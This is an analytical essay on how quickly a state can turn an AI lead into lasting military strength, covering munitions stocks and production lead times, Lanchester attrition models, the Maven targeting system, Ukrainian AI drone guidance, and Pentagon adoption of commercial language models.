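# How fast a state can turn an AI lead into lasting military strength

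## What military strength is made of and how it grows

A state turns an AI lead into military strength by using its better AI to improve, enlarge and replace its armed forces. Some of this is quick, because armed forces can load software that sorts satellite images or steers drones onto equipment they already own. The rest is slower, because a missile, for example, needs a rocket motor, a seeker and a factory with trained workers. How much lasting strength the state gains from its lead depends on how far AI can speed up the slower work before rivals catch up.

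A state has an AI lead when it has more capable AI than its rivals, or more computing power to run it. Researchers often measure the capability gap in time. The research group Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The gap looks smaller in test scores: Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports a 2.7 percent difference between the best American and Chinese models. Epoch AI also finds that models whose weights anyone can download trailed the best closed models by about four months in early 2026. None of these figures measures computing power, and a state with equally capable models but ten times as many chips as its rivals could still run far more AI.

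AI-enhanced forces are new or existing military units that use AI to improve their sensing, planning, guidance or control. They provide durable strength only if the state can replace them as fast as it loses them. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, argues in CSIS's *Reindustrialization and Great Power Competition* (2026) that a force with superb weapons but few of them deters an attack only for about the first 30 days of a war. Jensen reasons that an enemy who expects to outlast those days may still think the attack worthwhile. The 30-day figure deserves little weight because it comes from a schematic chart, not from evidence about how governments have decided, but the argument holds as long as the enemy can estimate stockpiles.

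### Stocks, flows and factories

To a first approximation, strength is the effectiveness of each weapon times the number of usable weapons in hand. That number is the stock. The flow is the number added or lost per month. Four relations tie them together:

- strength = effectiveness per weapon × stock
- next month's stock = this month's stock + production − losses
- production can be no higher than factory capacity
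- next month's capacity = this month's capacity + any new plant that comes into service

Losses include weapons that are used up when fired, such as missiles, as well as those the enemy destroys. Repair counts as production because a repaired launcher returns to the stock.

AI changes effectiveness, production and capacity at very different speeds. New guidance software can raise effectiveness within weeks. Raising production takes longer because it requires workers, parts and orders, and raising capacity also requires buildings and machine tools.

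Multiplying effectiveness by stock is a simplification that overstates the value of software. In the classic model of attrition, which the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised during the First World War, each side loses weapons at a rate proportional to the number and effectiveness of the enemy weapons shooting at it. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) sets out the result for a red side with R weapons of effectiveness r and a green side with G weapons of effectiveness g. The quantity rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle, and its sign determines which side survives. Because numbers are squared and effectiveness is not, a side with half as many weapons must make each of them four times as effective to draw, and doubling effectiveness is worth only as much as having 41 percent more weapons.

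This version assumes that every weapon can aim at every enemy weapon and that neither side sends reinforcements. *Lanchester combat models* notes that it is easy to add terms for growth or reinforcement to the equations, but that mixing aimed and unaimed fire makes them nonlinear. Real wars are more complicated than any of these variants. The plain product is good enough for tracking a stockpile over time, but it probably gives too little weight to numbers.

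### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical state starts a war with 10,000 weapons, makes 200 a month and loses 1,000 a month. If output stays flat, the stock shrinks by 800 a month and runs out after 12.5 months.

If output grows at a continuous monthly rate g, its doubling time is 0.69/g months, so doubling every six months means growing at about 11.5 percent a month. At that rate, production catches up with losses around month 14. The stock has by then fallen to its low of about 3,000, and it passes 10,000 again around month 23. If output doubles every twelve months instead, the stock runs out around month 15, roughly two months later than it would if output stayed constant.

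With these starting numbers, any doubling time longer than about eight and a half months ends in an empty stockpile. But after six months of war the three stocks stand at about 5,200 (flat), 5,400 (doubling yearly) and 5,700 (doubling half-yearly), so a general looking at the depots could hardly tell them apart.

Actual plans for advanced missiles are much slower than that. CSIS's *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?* (2026) reports that the Pentagon expects capacity for the PAC-3 MSE, the newest interceptor for the Patriot air defence system, to grow from roughly 600 a year to 2,000 by 2030. This is a goal for capacity, not missiles delivered, and it implies a doubling about every two and a half years.

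### Lead time

The example is generous in another way, because output starts rising on the first day. In practice there is a lead time, the time from placing an order to receiving the finished item. Mark Cancian and Chris Park, in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* (2026), start the clock earlier, when Congress provides the money, and divide the wait into three pieces:

- administrative lead time, from the appropriation to a signed contract
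- production lead time, from the contract to the first delivery
- lot production time, from the first delivery to the last

The 2027 order for the JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile, is forecast to take three successive stages of 6, 36 and 11 months. The last missile would arrive 53 months after the start of the fiscal year.

In the worked example, even a four-month delay in growth is enough to exhaust the stock, if output stays at 200 during the delay and then begins to double every six months. With a lead time of three years, the only extra weapons that arrive in time are those the state ordered before the war.

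In its 2026 air campaign against Iran, the United States fired Tomahawk cruise missiles far faster than it was building them. *The U.S. Munitions Problem* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), citing CSIS estimates, puts the prewar stock at more than 3,100 and the number fired in 39 days at more than 1,000. Cancian and Park put recent production below 200 a year. The United States was therefore firing close to 800 missiles a month and building fewer than 17. At that rate, the stock would have lasted about four months from the start of the war, and production would have made almost no difference. Cancian and Park write that the problem is now time, not money. The Navy has since requested 785 more Tomahawks in the 2027 budget, but current projections have the first of them arriving in March 2030 and the stock returning to its prewar level late that year.

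Those dates assume that none of the replacements are used. In August the Associated Press reported that renewed fighting with Iran had further depleted the stock of advanced interceptors (*Pentagon tells defense execs to submit plans in 3 weeks*, Fortune, 2026). Cancian and Park made their interceptor forecasts before that fighting, so the refill dates are probably too early.

### What better software changes

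Suppose first that the illustrative state, with flat output, gets software that makes every weapon twice as effective, but it still loses 1,000 weapons a month. It is then twice as strong in every month of the war, but its stock still runs out after 12.5 months.

Suppose instead that the software halves losses, to 500 a month, perhaps by warning crews of incoming fire. The stock then lasts 33 months even if output doesn't increase. If output also doubles every twelve months, which was too slow before, the stock never falls below about 7,300. Software gives a state more time to the extent that it reduces losses or the number of weapons each task needs, and that time can make industrial growth sufficient when it would otherwise be too slow.

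Evidence from Ukraine suggests that the number of weapons needed per target can fall sharply. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) reports that AI-enabled navigation raised drone hit rates from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, so that one or two drones can often achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine. In the example, a state that fires 1,000 weapons a month at eight per target hits 125 targets. At two per target, it would need only 250 weapons to hit the same number. With factories producing 200 a month, its stock would shrink by only 50 a month and last more than sixteen years.

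Commanders may, however, prefer to keep firing 1,000 a month and hit 500 targets, in which case the stock runs out on the same date as before. That could still be the right choice, because destroying more targets leaves fewer enemies to shoot back. In Lanchester's model, two equal forces of 10,000 weapons wipe each other out, but if one is twice as effective, it wins with about 7,100 weapons left. Greater effectiveness therefore reduces losses by shrinking the enemy force, though less so if the enemy can replace its weapons.

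Better guidance software also does much less for a stock of accurate missiles such as Tomahawks than for a stock of cheap, inaccurate weapons. The Ukrainian saving was so large because the drones had missed so often. A missile that already hits four times in five can save at most a fifth of its shots through better guidance.

### Mobilization

States have often had to enlarge their forces quickly without AI. In *What It Takes to Mobilize for War*, the defence analyst Todd Harrison (2026) distinguishes two kinds of mobilization. Operational mobilization activates, deploys and sustains existing forces. Strategic mobilization expands military power by raising spending, personnel and weapons production. In the accounting above, operational mobilization sends the stock to the front, where losses begin, and strategic mobilization raises production and capacity. An AI lead helps with operational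 mobilization almost at once, since planning and logistics are largely information problems. It is much less clear whether it helps as much with strategic mobilization.

Harrison uses the term "mobilization readiness" for a nation's ability to convert its resources into military power. It limits how fast a force can grow, how large it can get and how long it can sustain intense fighting. Harrison traces it to economic strength, workforce capacity, industrial capacity and political will, and warns against averaging them into one score because a shortage of any one can hold back the rest. Economists would call the scarcest input the binding constraint, since it sets total output however plentiful the others are.

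In American history that constraint has usually been equipment. Harrison writes that "it is much faster to draft new recruits than to equip them." Early in the Civil War, the Springfield armory was making 2,500 arms a month while volunteers joined in large numbers. In 1917 military manpower grew about tenfold within months, yet American factories made only 10 percent of the artillery and tanks, and 20 percent of the aircraft, that American forces used in the First World War. Before the Second World War, some recruits trained with sticks. The United States began each of those wars with a tiny army and now keeps a large one, so the opening months of a new war would look different. But weapons have become harder to make since then, so if anything the gap between how fast the country can recruit soldiers and how fast it can equip them has widened.

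Harrison expects the tightest limits on a modern mobilization to arise before final assembly, from specialised suppliers, scarce skills, software integration and critical materials. Better AI could directly help with software integration and might ease the shortage of skills, but it would do much less to make up for a missing supplier or mineral. Harrison also suggests that data centre capacity may come to limit how far forces can expand.

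All of this assumes that someone is comparing planned production with expected losses, which the United States does poorly. *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found no overarching plan tying munitions production and funding to requirements.

### The stages and their time scales

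| Stage | Rough time scale (argued for in later sections) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Adding AI software to existing forces | Weeks to months | In use in Ukraine; an official target in the United States |
| Armed forces learning to use it well | Months to years | Under way |
| More missiles from existing plants | Two to four years from order to delivery | Ordered or requested |
| Mass-produced cheap drones | Months to two years | Partly delivered, largely planned |
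| New plants and their inputs | Four to seven years | Announced, some under construction |
| Industry run by AI and robots | One to two years per doubling, once it exists | Projected by a model |

The American target for software comes from a January 2026 memorandum that directs the Defense Department to become an "AI-first warfighting force" (Courtney, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, 2026). Under the memorandum, the department should be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release (Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026). Meeting that deadline would put a new model on military networks but would not by itself make any unit fight better.

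The range for missiles reflects manufacturing lead times of 25 to 51 months, which CSIS takes from the armed services' budget documents. The same analysis describes an American plan to field about 300,000 drones by the end of 2027, two years after the programme began. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* (2026) likewise expects cheap missiles and drones to arrive sooner and in larger numbers than the older munitions. It adds that the framework agreements behind much of the planned expansion are not binding contracts, although the Pentagon has followed several with firm multiyear awards.

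The last row assumes full automation, meaning that AI and robots can do every task that production needs. On that assumption, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) calculates that an economy could double in about a year, or in about two years at moderate savings rates. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Forethought expects such growth to start later and proceed more slowly than the rapid improvement of AI itself.

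## Adding AI to forces that already exist

AI can improve equipment already in service by making each weapon more effective, reducing losses or keeping more weapons in working order. These upgrades add no weapons, which limits what they can achieve.

The public evidence is uneven. Machine-vision guidance for small drones has been used a lot in combat, but there are few careful measurements of how well it works. There are many figures on how much people use command software and hardly any on what it accomplishes. Outsiders have very little evidence about AI in logistics and cyber operations.

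### Finding targets

Armed forces collect far more imagery than their analysts can look at. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review the images it collects in a day, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Image-recognition software can scan the images first and mark the vehicles and buildings that an analyst should check.

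The main American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written reports on one map and labels possible targets for people to confirm. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, says analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

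The best-known measurement comes from a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the most efficient targeting cell of the Iraq war. The corps did this with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000, but it did not exceed the older cell's output. It also wasn't fighting a real enemy, and the two cells were about twenty years apart, so Maven can't account for the whole difference. An unnamed official has claimed that image recognition made targeting ten times faster and that language models then made it five times faster again. CSIS repeats both figures without supporting data.

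The first large wartime test was Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day. American forces struck more than 1,000 on the first day, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. These counts are weak evidence of AI's effect, because planners normally prepare the opening strikes of a war well in advance and the total also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what all the activity on Maven had produced (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*). Commanders clearly relied on the system heavily, but nobody outside the government can say how many of those strikes they would have managed without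 it.

Bad data is the obvious way for this to fail. On the first day of the campaign, an American cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to preliminary findings, the cause was outdated intelligence that still showed the building as part of a military base. The school had been fenced off from that base between 2013 and 2016, according to a New York Times analysis described in Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026). Officials told the newspaper that new technology probably did not cause the error, and Klare considers AI's role unclear. Still, faster software does not correct outdated intelligence, and it leaves people less time to notice the mistake. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, fears that human approval could become a formality.

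Image recognition models also work poorly in conditions that differ from their training data. Breaking Defense (2025) reports from Ukraine that a model trained on high-altitude reconnaissance video may be little use on a low-flying attack drone, and that even the type of camera matters. Each new front, season or enemy disguise can require new data.

Extending a finished system to more people is quick, although building Maven took years after the project started in 2017. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes an official who put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. From May 2025 to September 2026, the number doubled roughly every seven months. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened the system to all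 its commands in October.

### Planning and command

Once a commander has chosen a target, Maven compares the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and ranks the options. Language models can summarise intelligence reports, answer questions about the battlefield and draft plans. After an attack, the system can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, according to Klare. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that staff had previously moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

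Computing power is the scarce input here. Breaking Defense reports that during the Iran campaign, peak daily use of Maven's language models rose about 45-fold, and that at one point users went through roughly 20 billion tokens a day. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. A heavy individual user might go through 250,000 a day, so the military total equals the use of about 80,000 such people. These figures don't measure whether the models' work helped.

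Buying more commercial capacity would not fully solve the problem. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said at the conference Harper covered that the department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres. It has asked Congress to fund secure ones of its own. A state could therefore lead in total computing power but still have too little on the networks its commanders use.

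A state could also lose access to a model. Until early 2026, Anthropic supplied all the language models in Maven. The company refused to permit "any lawful use" of Claude and kept its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump told agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Other developers have since agreed to supply classified networks, but CSIS quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying that connecting new models to those networks takes a lot of work. That work makes the 30-day target for deploying the latest models look optimistic.

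General assistants have spread faster than Maven. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial chatbots, in December 2025. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that by September 2026 about 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used the portal, and about 500,000 used it nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a higher figure from the same month. Staff have also used the portal to build about 100,000 agents, programs that carry out routine tasks on their own.

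Most of this is office work. Michael has described an annual report to Congress that once took 200 hours of staff time and now takes five (ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*). This is one official's example, and reports are probably among the easiest tasks to speed up. Mack Institute's *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military* projects potential productivity gains of up to 17 percent across military and civilian functions. Even if that projection proves right, the state becomes stronger only if staff use the time saved for work that matters in a war.

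### Guidance that survives jamming

Most small attack drones miss their targets. Pilots steer them by video over a radio link, which the enemy jams most heavily around the things it values most. With machine-vision guidance, the pilot picks a target while the link still works, and a computer on the drone then tracks it and steers the final stretch.

Adding AI to a drone takes little hardware. One Ukrainian kit, ZIR, is a camera and computer in a module about the size of a bar of soap. A CSIS study of Ukrainian drones found that fitting it to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month, and that operators can learn to use such systems in half an hour to a day. The models are small enough to run on cheap chips on board, so they don't need a data centre during the flight.

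CSIS's estimate that this guidance raises hit rates from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent comes from dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, not from a trial comparing similar drones with and without the kit. Some of the interviewees sell the equipment. The study's figures are also slightly inconsistent. It describes strikes as three to four times more likely to succeed, but its two ranges imply 3.5 to 8 times. And it reports that highly skilled pilots already hit 30 to 50 percent of the time without the kit, so a rise to 70–80 percent is a gain of 1.4 to 2.7 times for them. A threefold gain seems a reasonable guess for an average pilot, with much less for an expert.

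A hit may also not destroy a tank, because the guidance usually gets the drone to the tank but cannot reliably pick out its weakest point. Bad weather, camouflage and fast-moving targets still cause trouble, and developers must keep retraining the models as the enemy changes its decoys.

Ukraine needed a year or two to go from its first bulk order to wide use. It began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones in all. If those 10,000 hit 60 percent of the time and the rest 20 percent, they raised the fleet's average hit rate from 20 to 20.2 percent. According to Axe's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026), AI targeting reached small quadcopters on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. The longer-range drones have been striking Russian supply convoys since the spring of 2026. Axe thinks they may prove decisive,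 though this is still a forecast.

### The Lancet and the value of a good partner

Russia's best-documented example is the Lancet, a one-way attack drone made by the Russian company ZALA that can circle while it waits for a target. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) cites open-source trackers that recorded about 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024, at $30,000 to $35,000 per drone. Russia claimed that 77.7 percent of the strikes hit their targets.

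That percentage is weak evidence of AI's effect. It comes from one of the warring sides, and open-source trackers depend heavily on published strike footage, which tends to leave out misses. There is also no comparison with Lancets that lacked automatic targeting. Some Lancets used smuggled American chips for automatic targeting, but others may have hit because a person was steering.

The Lancet probably owes much of its success to the reconnaissance drone that works with it. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, describes how a ZALA reconnaissance drone watches for Ukrainian guns to fire, directs a Lancet to them and stays overhead to check the damage. The newer Z-16E version uses machine vision to detect and track targets. In January 2026 a Lancet destroyed a Gepard anti-aircraft gun after a Z-16 had passed on the gun's position. Ruzic writes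 that ZALA makes modifications within weeks of operators' complaints, so both drones keep improving while in service. Ukrainian gunners have responded by hiding their guns better and moving them straight after firing.

Russia is also adding machine vision to cheaper drones. The developers of one, called Tyuvik, say it can finish an attack on its own after an operator picks the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The institute also reports that both sides have struggled to make such drones work.

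Both sides also counter jamming without AI, by flying drones that trail a hair-thin optical fibre, which carries the pilot's commands in place of radio. Molloy reports that their typical range in January 2026 was 15 to 25 kilometres. The spool is heavy and the fibre snags on trees, so machine vision still has advantages, particularly at longer ranges. But it is often fairer to compare AI-guided drones with fibre-optic drones than with jammed ones, and the benefit of AI is then smaller.

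### One operator, several vehicles

If drones could fly most of a mission by themselves, one person could supervise several of them. This would matter a great deal to a country like Ukraine, which is short of soldiers. The drones would need to navigate, avoid each other and report back over a link that the enemy is trying to cut.

So far there is little evidence of what AI adds to existing forces. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people operated all the machines manually from a distance. In 2025 CSIS found that coordinated groups of drones had not moved beyond small-scale experiments. The Russian firm Kaysant claims that operators can launch several of its Artemis-10 drones in sequence and manage them from one control panel, according to a EurAsian Times opinion piece, *New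 Russian Drones “Reshape” Ukraine War; AI-Powered Autonomy Outmaneuvers Kiev’s Defenses*. Doing this under fire would be much harder than doing it in a demonstration.

If software that lets one operator manage several drones at once arrives, it will relieve a shortage of crews but quickly expose a shortage of drones. If 100 operators each launch ten single-use drones a day, one at a time, a stock of 10,000 lasts ten days. If each operator can manage five at a time, and commanders use that full capacity, the same stock lasts two days.

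### Maintenance and logistics

A weapon waiting for a spare part is not usable. Software that studies repair records, sensor readings and parts inventories could predict failures and send parts where they will be needed. If a force has 1,000 aircraft and raises the share ready to fly from 60 to 75 percent, it gains 150 usable aircraft without building any. Even perfect maintenance could add only 400, because the other 600 were already ready to fly.

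Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. Yet Stanley said later the same month that the department was not good at connecting its supply chain data, from early suppliers through to procurement and logistics (Harper). The software could run within weeks, but it can't do much until someone connects the records, many of which belong to private suppliers.

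### Cyber operations

Cyber operations are the least limited by stockpiles, because copying an attack program costs almost nothing. They require capable models, computing power, knowledge of the target network and a way into it. AI can speed up the search for software flaws, but defenders can also use it to find and repair those flaws first. CSIS suggests that coding agents could in principle make Maven more secure, though neither the Pentagon nor its contractors have confirmed using them for that.

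A state could start using a new model in cyber operations within days, but gaining access to an isolated military network might take months. The attacker can lose that access when the defender changes a password or installs an update, and may not know whether an operation will work until it is needed. Governments keep most of the results secret, so any estimate of how much AI has added to military cyber power would be a guess.

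### The ceiling

Suppose a state has 10,000 one-way attack drones, and better guidance raises their hit rate from 20 to 60 percent. They would then score 6,000 hits instead of 2,000. At the old hit rate, the state would need 30,000 drones to score that many, so the upgrade adds as many hits as 20,000 extra drones would, without requiring a new factory.

| Hit rate | Drones fired per month | Hits per month | Stock lasts | Total hits |
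|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1,000 | 200 | 10 months | 2,000 |
| 60 percent | 333 | 200 | 30 months | 6,000 |
| 60 percent | 1,000 | 600 | 10 months | 6,000 |
| 60 percent | 3,000 | 1,800 | 3.3 months | 6,000 |

The state gets this gain once. Any replacement drones will also be three times as likely to hit as the old ones, but the hit rate is now 60 percent, so it cannot triple again. Even perfect guidance would add only two-thirds more hits. The total stays at 6,000 hits until more drones arrive, however quickly the commander fires.

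Faster targeting has a similar limit. The number of strikes a force can make in a day is limited by the smallest of three things: the targets it has found and approved, the missions its aircraft and crews can carry out, and the weapons it has available. Maven raises the first. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that the system can propose up to 1,000 targets an hour, enough to cover the whole 38-day list for Iran in about 13 hours. The campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, according to CSIS figures that Al-Monitor (2026) cites. Human review and a shrinking supply of targets worth hitting must explain some of that gap. But if Maven can propose anywhere near 1,000 targets an hour, finding targets did not limit the pace of the campaign.

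When weapons are scarce, better targeting uses them up sooner. The Iran war drew down some stocks quickly. FPRI (2026) found that the fastest declines were in the weapons that are hardest to replace, such as air-defence interceptors and long-range strike missiles, while many high-volume weapons remained plentiful. Stanley praised Maven's record in the campaign but asked whether American supply chains could sustain that pace for months or years.

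Sources differ on whether the shortages changed the war itself. According to *Part 4* (2026) of Small Wars Journal's munitions series, the shortages would not constrain operations against Iran but would seriously weaken preparations for a later war. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) has since described reports that a lack of interceptors persuaded President Trump to call off a major attack. Both could be right, since a force may have plenty of bombs and still hesitate to attack if it cannot protect its bases from retaliation.

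Using weapons early can still make sense, because each missile launcher destroyed saves interceptors later. Iran's daily missile and drone attacks fell by 80 to 90 percent from their initial peak, according to RUSI, a British defence institute. Iran may also have been saving its weapons, so the strikes may not account for the entire drop. If they caused even half of it, the interceptors saved offset part of the munitions that fast targeting used up.

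### Could much better AI find larger gains?

All these results come from the AI of the past few years. A far more capable system might find uses for existing equipment that no officer has thought of. People have underestimated such improvements before. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who flew attack drones in Ukraine until early 2025, was disillusioned because jamming defeated so many of them. According to Axe, AI guidance had largely solved that problem just over a year later.

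How much AI can add to an existing force depends on what it is improving. Perfect guidance would raise a drone's hit rate from 20 percent to 100 percent, a fivefold gain, but it would add little to missiles that are already accurate. Software can't enlarge a warhead, and there is a limit to how much range it can get from a tank of fuel.

The value of each hit has no such obvious limit. Molloy reports that Ukrainian strikes on at least 15 Russian oil refineries between January and May 2026 left nearly 40 percent of Russia's primary refining capacity offline. Ukrainian planners chose those targets, and an AI that understood an enemy's economy and supply lines much better than they do might choose better ones. But even with well-chosen targets, Ukraine still needed large numbers of attacks, and it flew about 30,000 long-range sorties in 2025.

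Better AI might also let cheap weapons do the job of expensive ones. Interceptor drones cost $1,000 to $5,000, while air-defence missiles cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, so better interceptor drones could ease the shortage of missiles, the scarcest stock. Drones that could fly home and land by themselves would help even more, because each could be reused until the enemy shot it down, rather than used only once as in the example above.

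On generous assumptions, AI might make guidance perfect, which multiplies hits by five, and pick targets worth twice as much. The 10,000 drones would then be as effective as 100,000 without AI. A gain of that size can't be ruled out, and it could decide a short war before production mattered. It is much less reassuring in a long war, because if the enemy is still fighting when those drones run out, the tenfold improvement applies only to new drones from the factories.

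## How long armed forces take to absorb AI

Better software doesn't strengthen a force until its units have it, are allowed to use it on the data they need and know what to do with it. In September 2026 an unnamed American official said that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer got as much done as four hours on government systems. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the official could not build agents on GenAI.mil, link other programs to it or let it work inside an email inbox. Staff have reportedly built 100,000 agents on the portal, so access may differ between offices. The twelvefold figure is one person's estimate, but the leading models are not twelve times better than one another, so most of the difference presumably comes from what the model is connected to and allowed to do.

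### The steps and how long they take

Before an armed force can use a commercial firm's AI, it needs a contract. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed managers at AI firms. The managers saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer, but its contract law and buying procedures were among the biggest obstacles to working with it. The firms wanted quick awards and freedom to change the product as they worked, whereas traditional defence contracts fix the requirements in advance. The Pentagon can already use more flexible agreements, known as other transactions, and Bowne recommended using them more.

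Security approval comes next. When the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, officials said that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived almost nine months later, on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). By then both had cleared Impact Level 5, the approval for sensitive but unclassified data. It isn't clear how much of the wait was due to the security review, but the wait was far longer than the department's 30-day target, and it only got the models onto an office network.

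Classified networks and old equipment take more work. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that most military AI programmes get stuck between the prototype and trusted use. They need clean data, secure computing, clear authority and links to systems not designed for this pace. The Pentagon's removal of Claude is the best evidence of how long such work takes. The department ordered it in March 2026 and planned to finish by the end of August. By 10 September about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models, and Maven had switched months earlier. Citing the BBC, the Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by 5 October and missed its target because Claude was in so many systems. So the swap took about seven months, even though the users already knew how to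 work with a language model.

Some models also can't be run outside the data centre. The Cipher Brief reports that OpenAI's Pentagon contract allows access only through the cloud, which rules out using its models in weapons and field equipment that must keep working when the enemy cuts their connection. In March, the Army announced a project to build AI for such conditions, but the project is still at an early stage.

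Testing can take the longest. Ruzic puts the time from concept to deployment in Western defence programmes at five to ten years. That range includes design and manufacture, so it overstates the delay for software alone.

The training people need to use AI varies widely. One day is enough for Ukraine's drone guidance kits, but office staff may need more pressure to learn. Partly for that reason, one American official refuses to look at any work that the team hasn't run through AI at least once.

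Armed forces are often slowest to change their doctrine (the agreed way of fighting) and who commands whom. The US Navy could have begun adopting radio in 1899 but took 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

| Step | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and terms of use | Pentagon and Anthropic | Months of talks, then no agreement |
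| Security approval | ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil | Up to nine months |
| Connection to classified systems | Replacing Claude | About seven months |
| Design, testing and certification | Western defence programmes | Five to ten years |
| Basic training | Ukrainian drone guidance kit | Half an hour to a day |
| Doctrine and command | Radio in the US Navy | 15 years |

These times can't simply be added up, because the steps overlap and the examples come from different technologies.

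Slow adoption shrinks a lead only if the rival adopts faster. Suppose a state's models are L months ahead of a rival's, its armed forces take A months to adopt a new model, and the rival's take B months. The AI in its forces is then L + B − A months ahead. If L is seven months, Epoch AI's average gap, and both sides take nine months to adopt, the military lead is still seven months. If the rival needs only two months, the lead disappears. The Cipher Brief calls the American lead in models effectively meaningless in military terms because adoption takes years, but that follows only if China adopts faster.

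### Did the dispute with Anthropic delay access?

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to a court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth demanded on 24 February that Anthropic accept the term, Anthropic refused two days later, and the removal order followed on 6 March.

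The Pentagon lost access to Claude because of the dispute, and Claude never reached GenAI.mil. People on classified networks probably still had AI, because the order let offices keep Claude while they connected a replacement. The larger loss was probably the time engineers spent on the switch, which could have gone into new uses. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, says that Maven's users prefer the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and find Grok much faster than both. Michael has an obvious interest in saying so, but he also concedes that relying on a single model was a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

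The courts have not fully settled the matter. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in September, a month after a San Francisco judge struck down a parallel designation under another law. The majority took seriously the Pentagon's fear that an overly restricted model could shut down mid-operation. Anthropic argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Both positions rest partly on claims about how models behave under pressure, which realistic testing could help settle.

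The United States could replace one leading developer in seven months because it had several others. A country with only one good supplier would have had to accept that supplier's terms or go without.

### Two theories of who adopts first

The political scientist Michael Horowitz developed adoption-capacity theory to explain why some armed forces take up an innovation and others don't. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, he argues that a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation able to change how it recruits, trains and fights. Higher costs reduce the number of states that can afford an innovation, and greater demands for reorganisation reduce the number that can use it well, even among rich states. States that lack enough money or the ability to reorganise may look for a substitute, such as an alliance.

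In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine and suggests that, if private companies drive its development, military uses could spread quickly and leave innovators with little advantage. In a later essay in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz still expects this for most uses but adds that armed forces might have to change their organisation considerably to use AI effectively.

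On this theory, chatbots should spread quickly almost everywhere, since they cost little per user and don't require the organisation to change. Units in which drones replace infantry or pilots should spread slowly in large, established armed forces. This is roughly what has happened so far. More than half of the Pentagon's personnel used GenAI.mil within nine months, but the department did not announce a command for autonomous warfare until the fifth year of the war in Ukraine. Ukraine reorganised much faster with far less money. However, it was fighting for its survival, so it is hard to tell how much of its speed came from a flexible organisation rather than fear of defeat.

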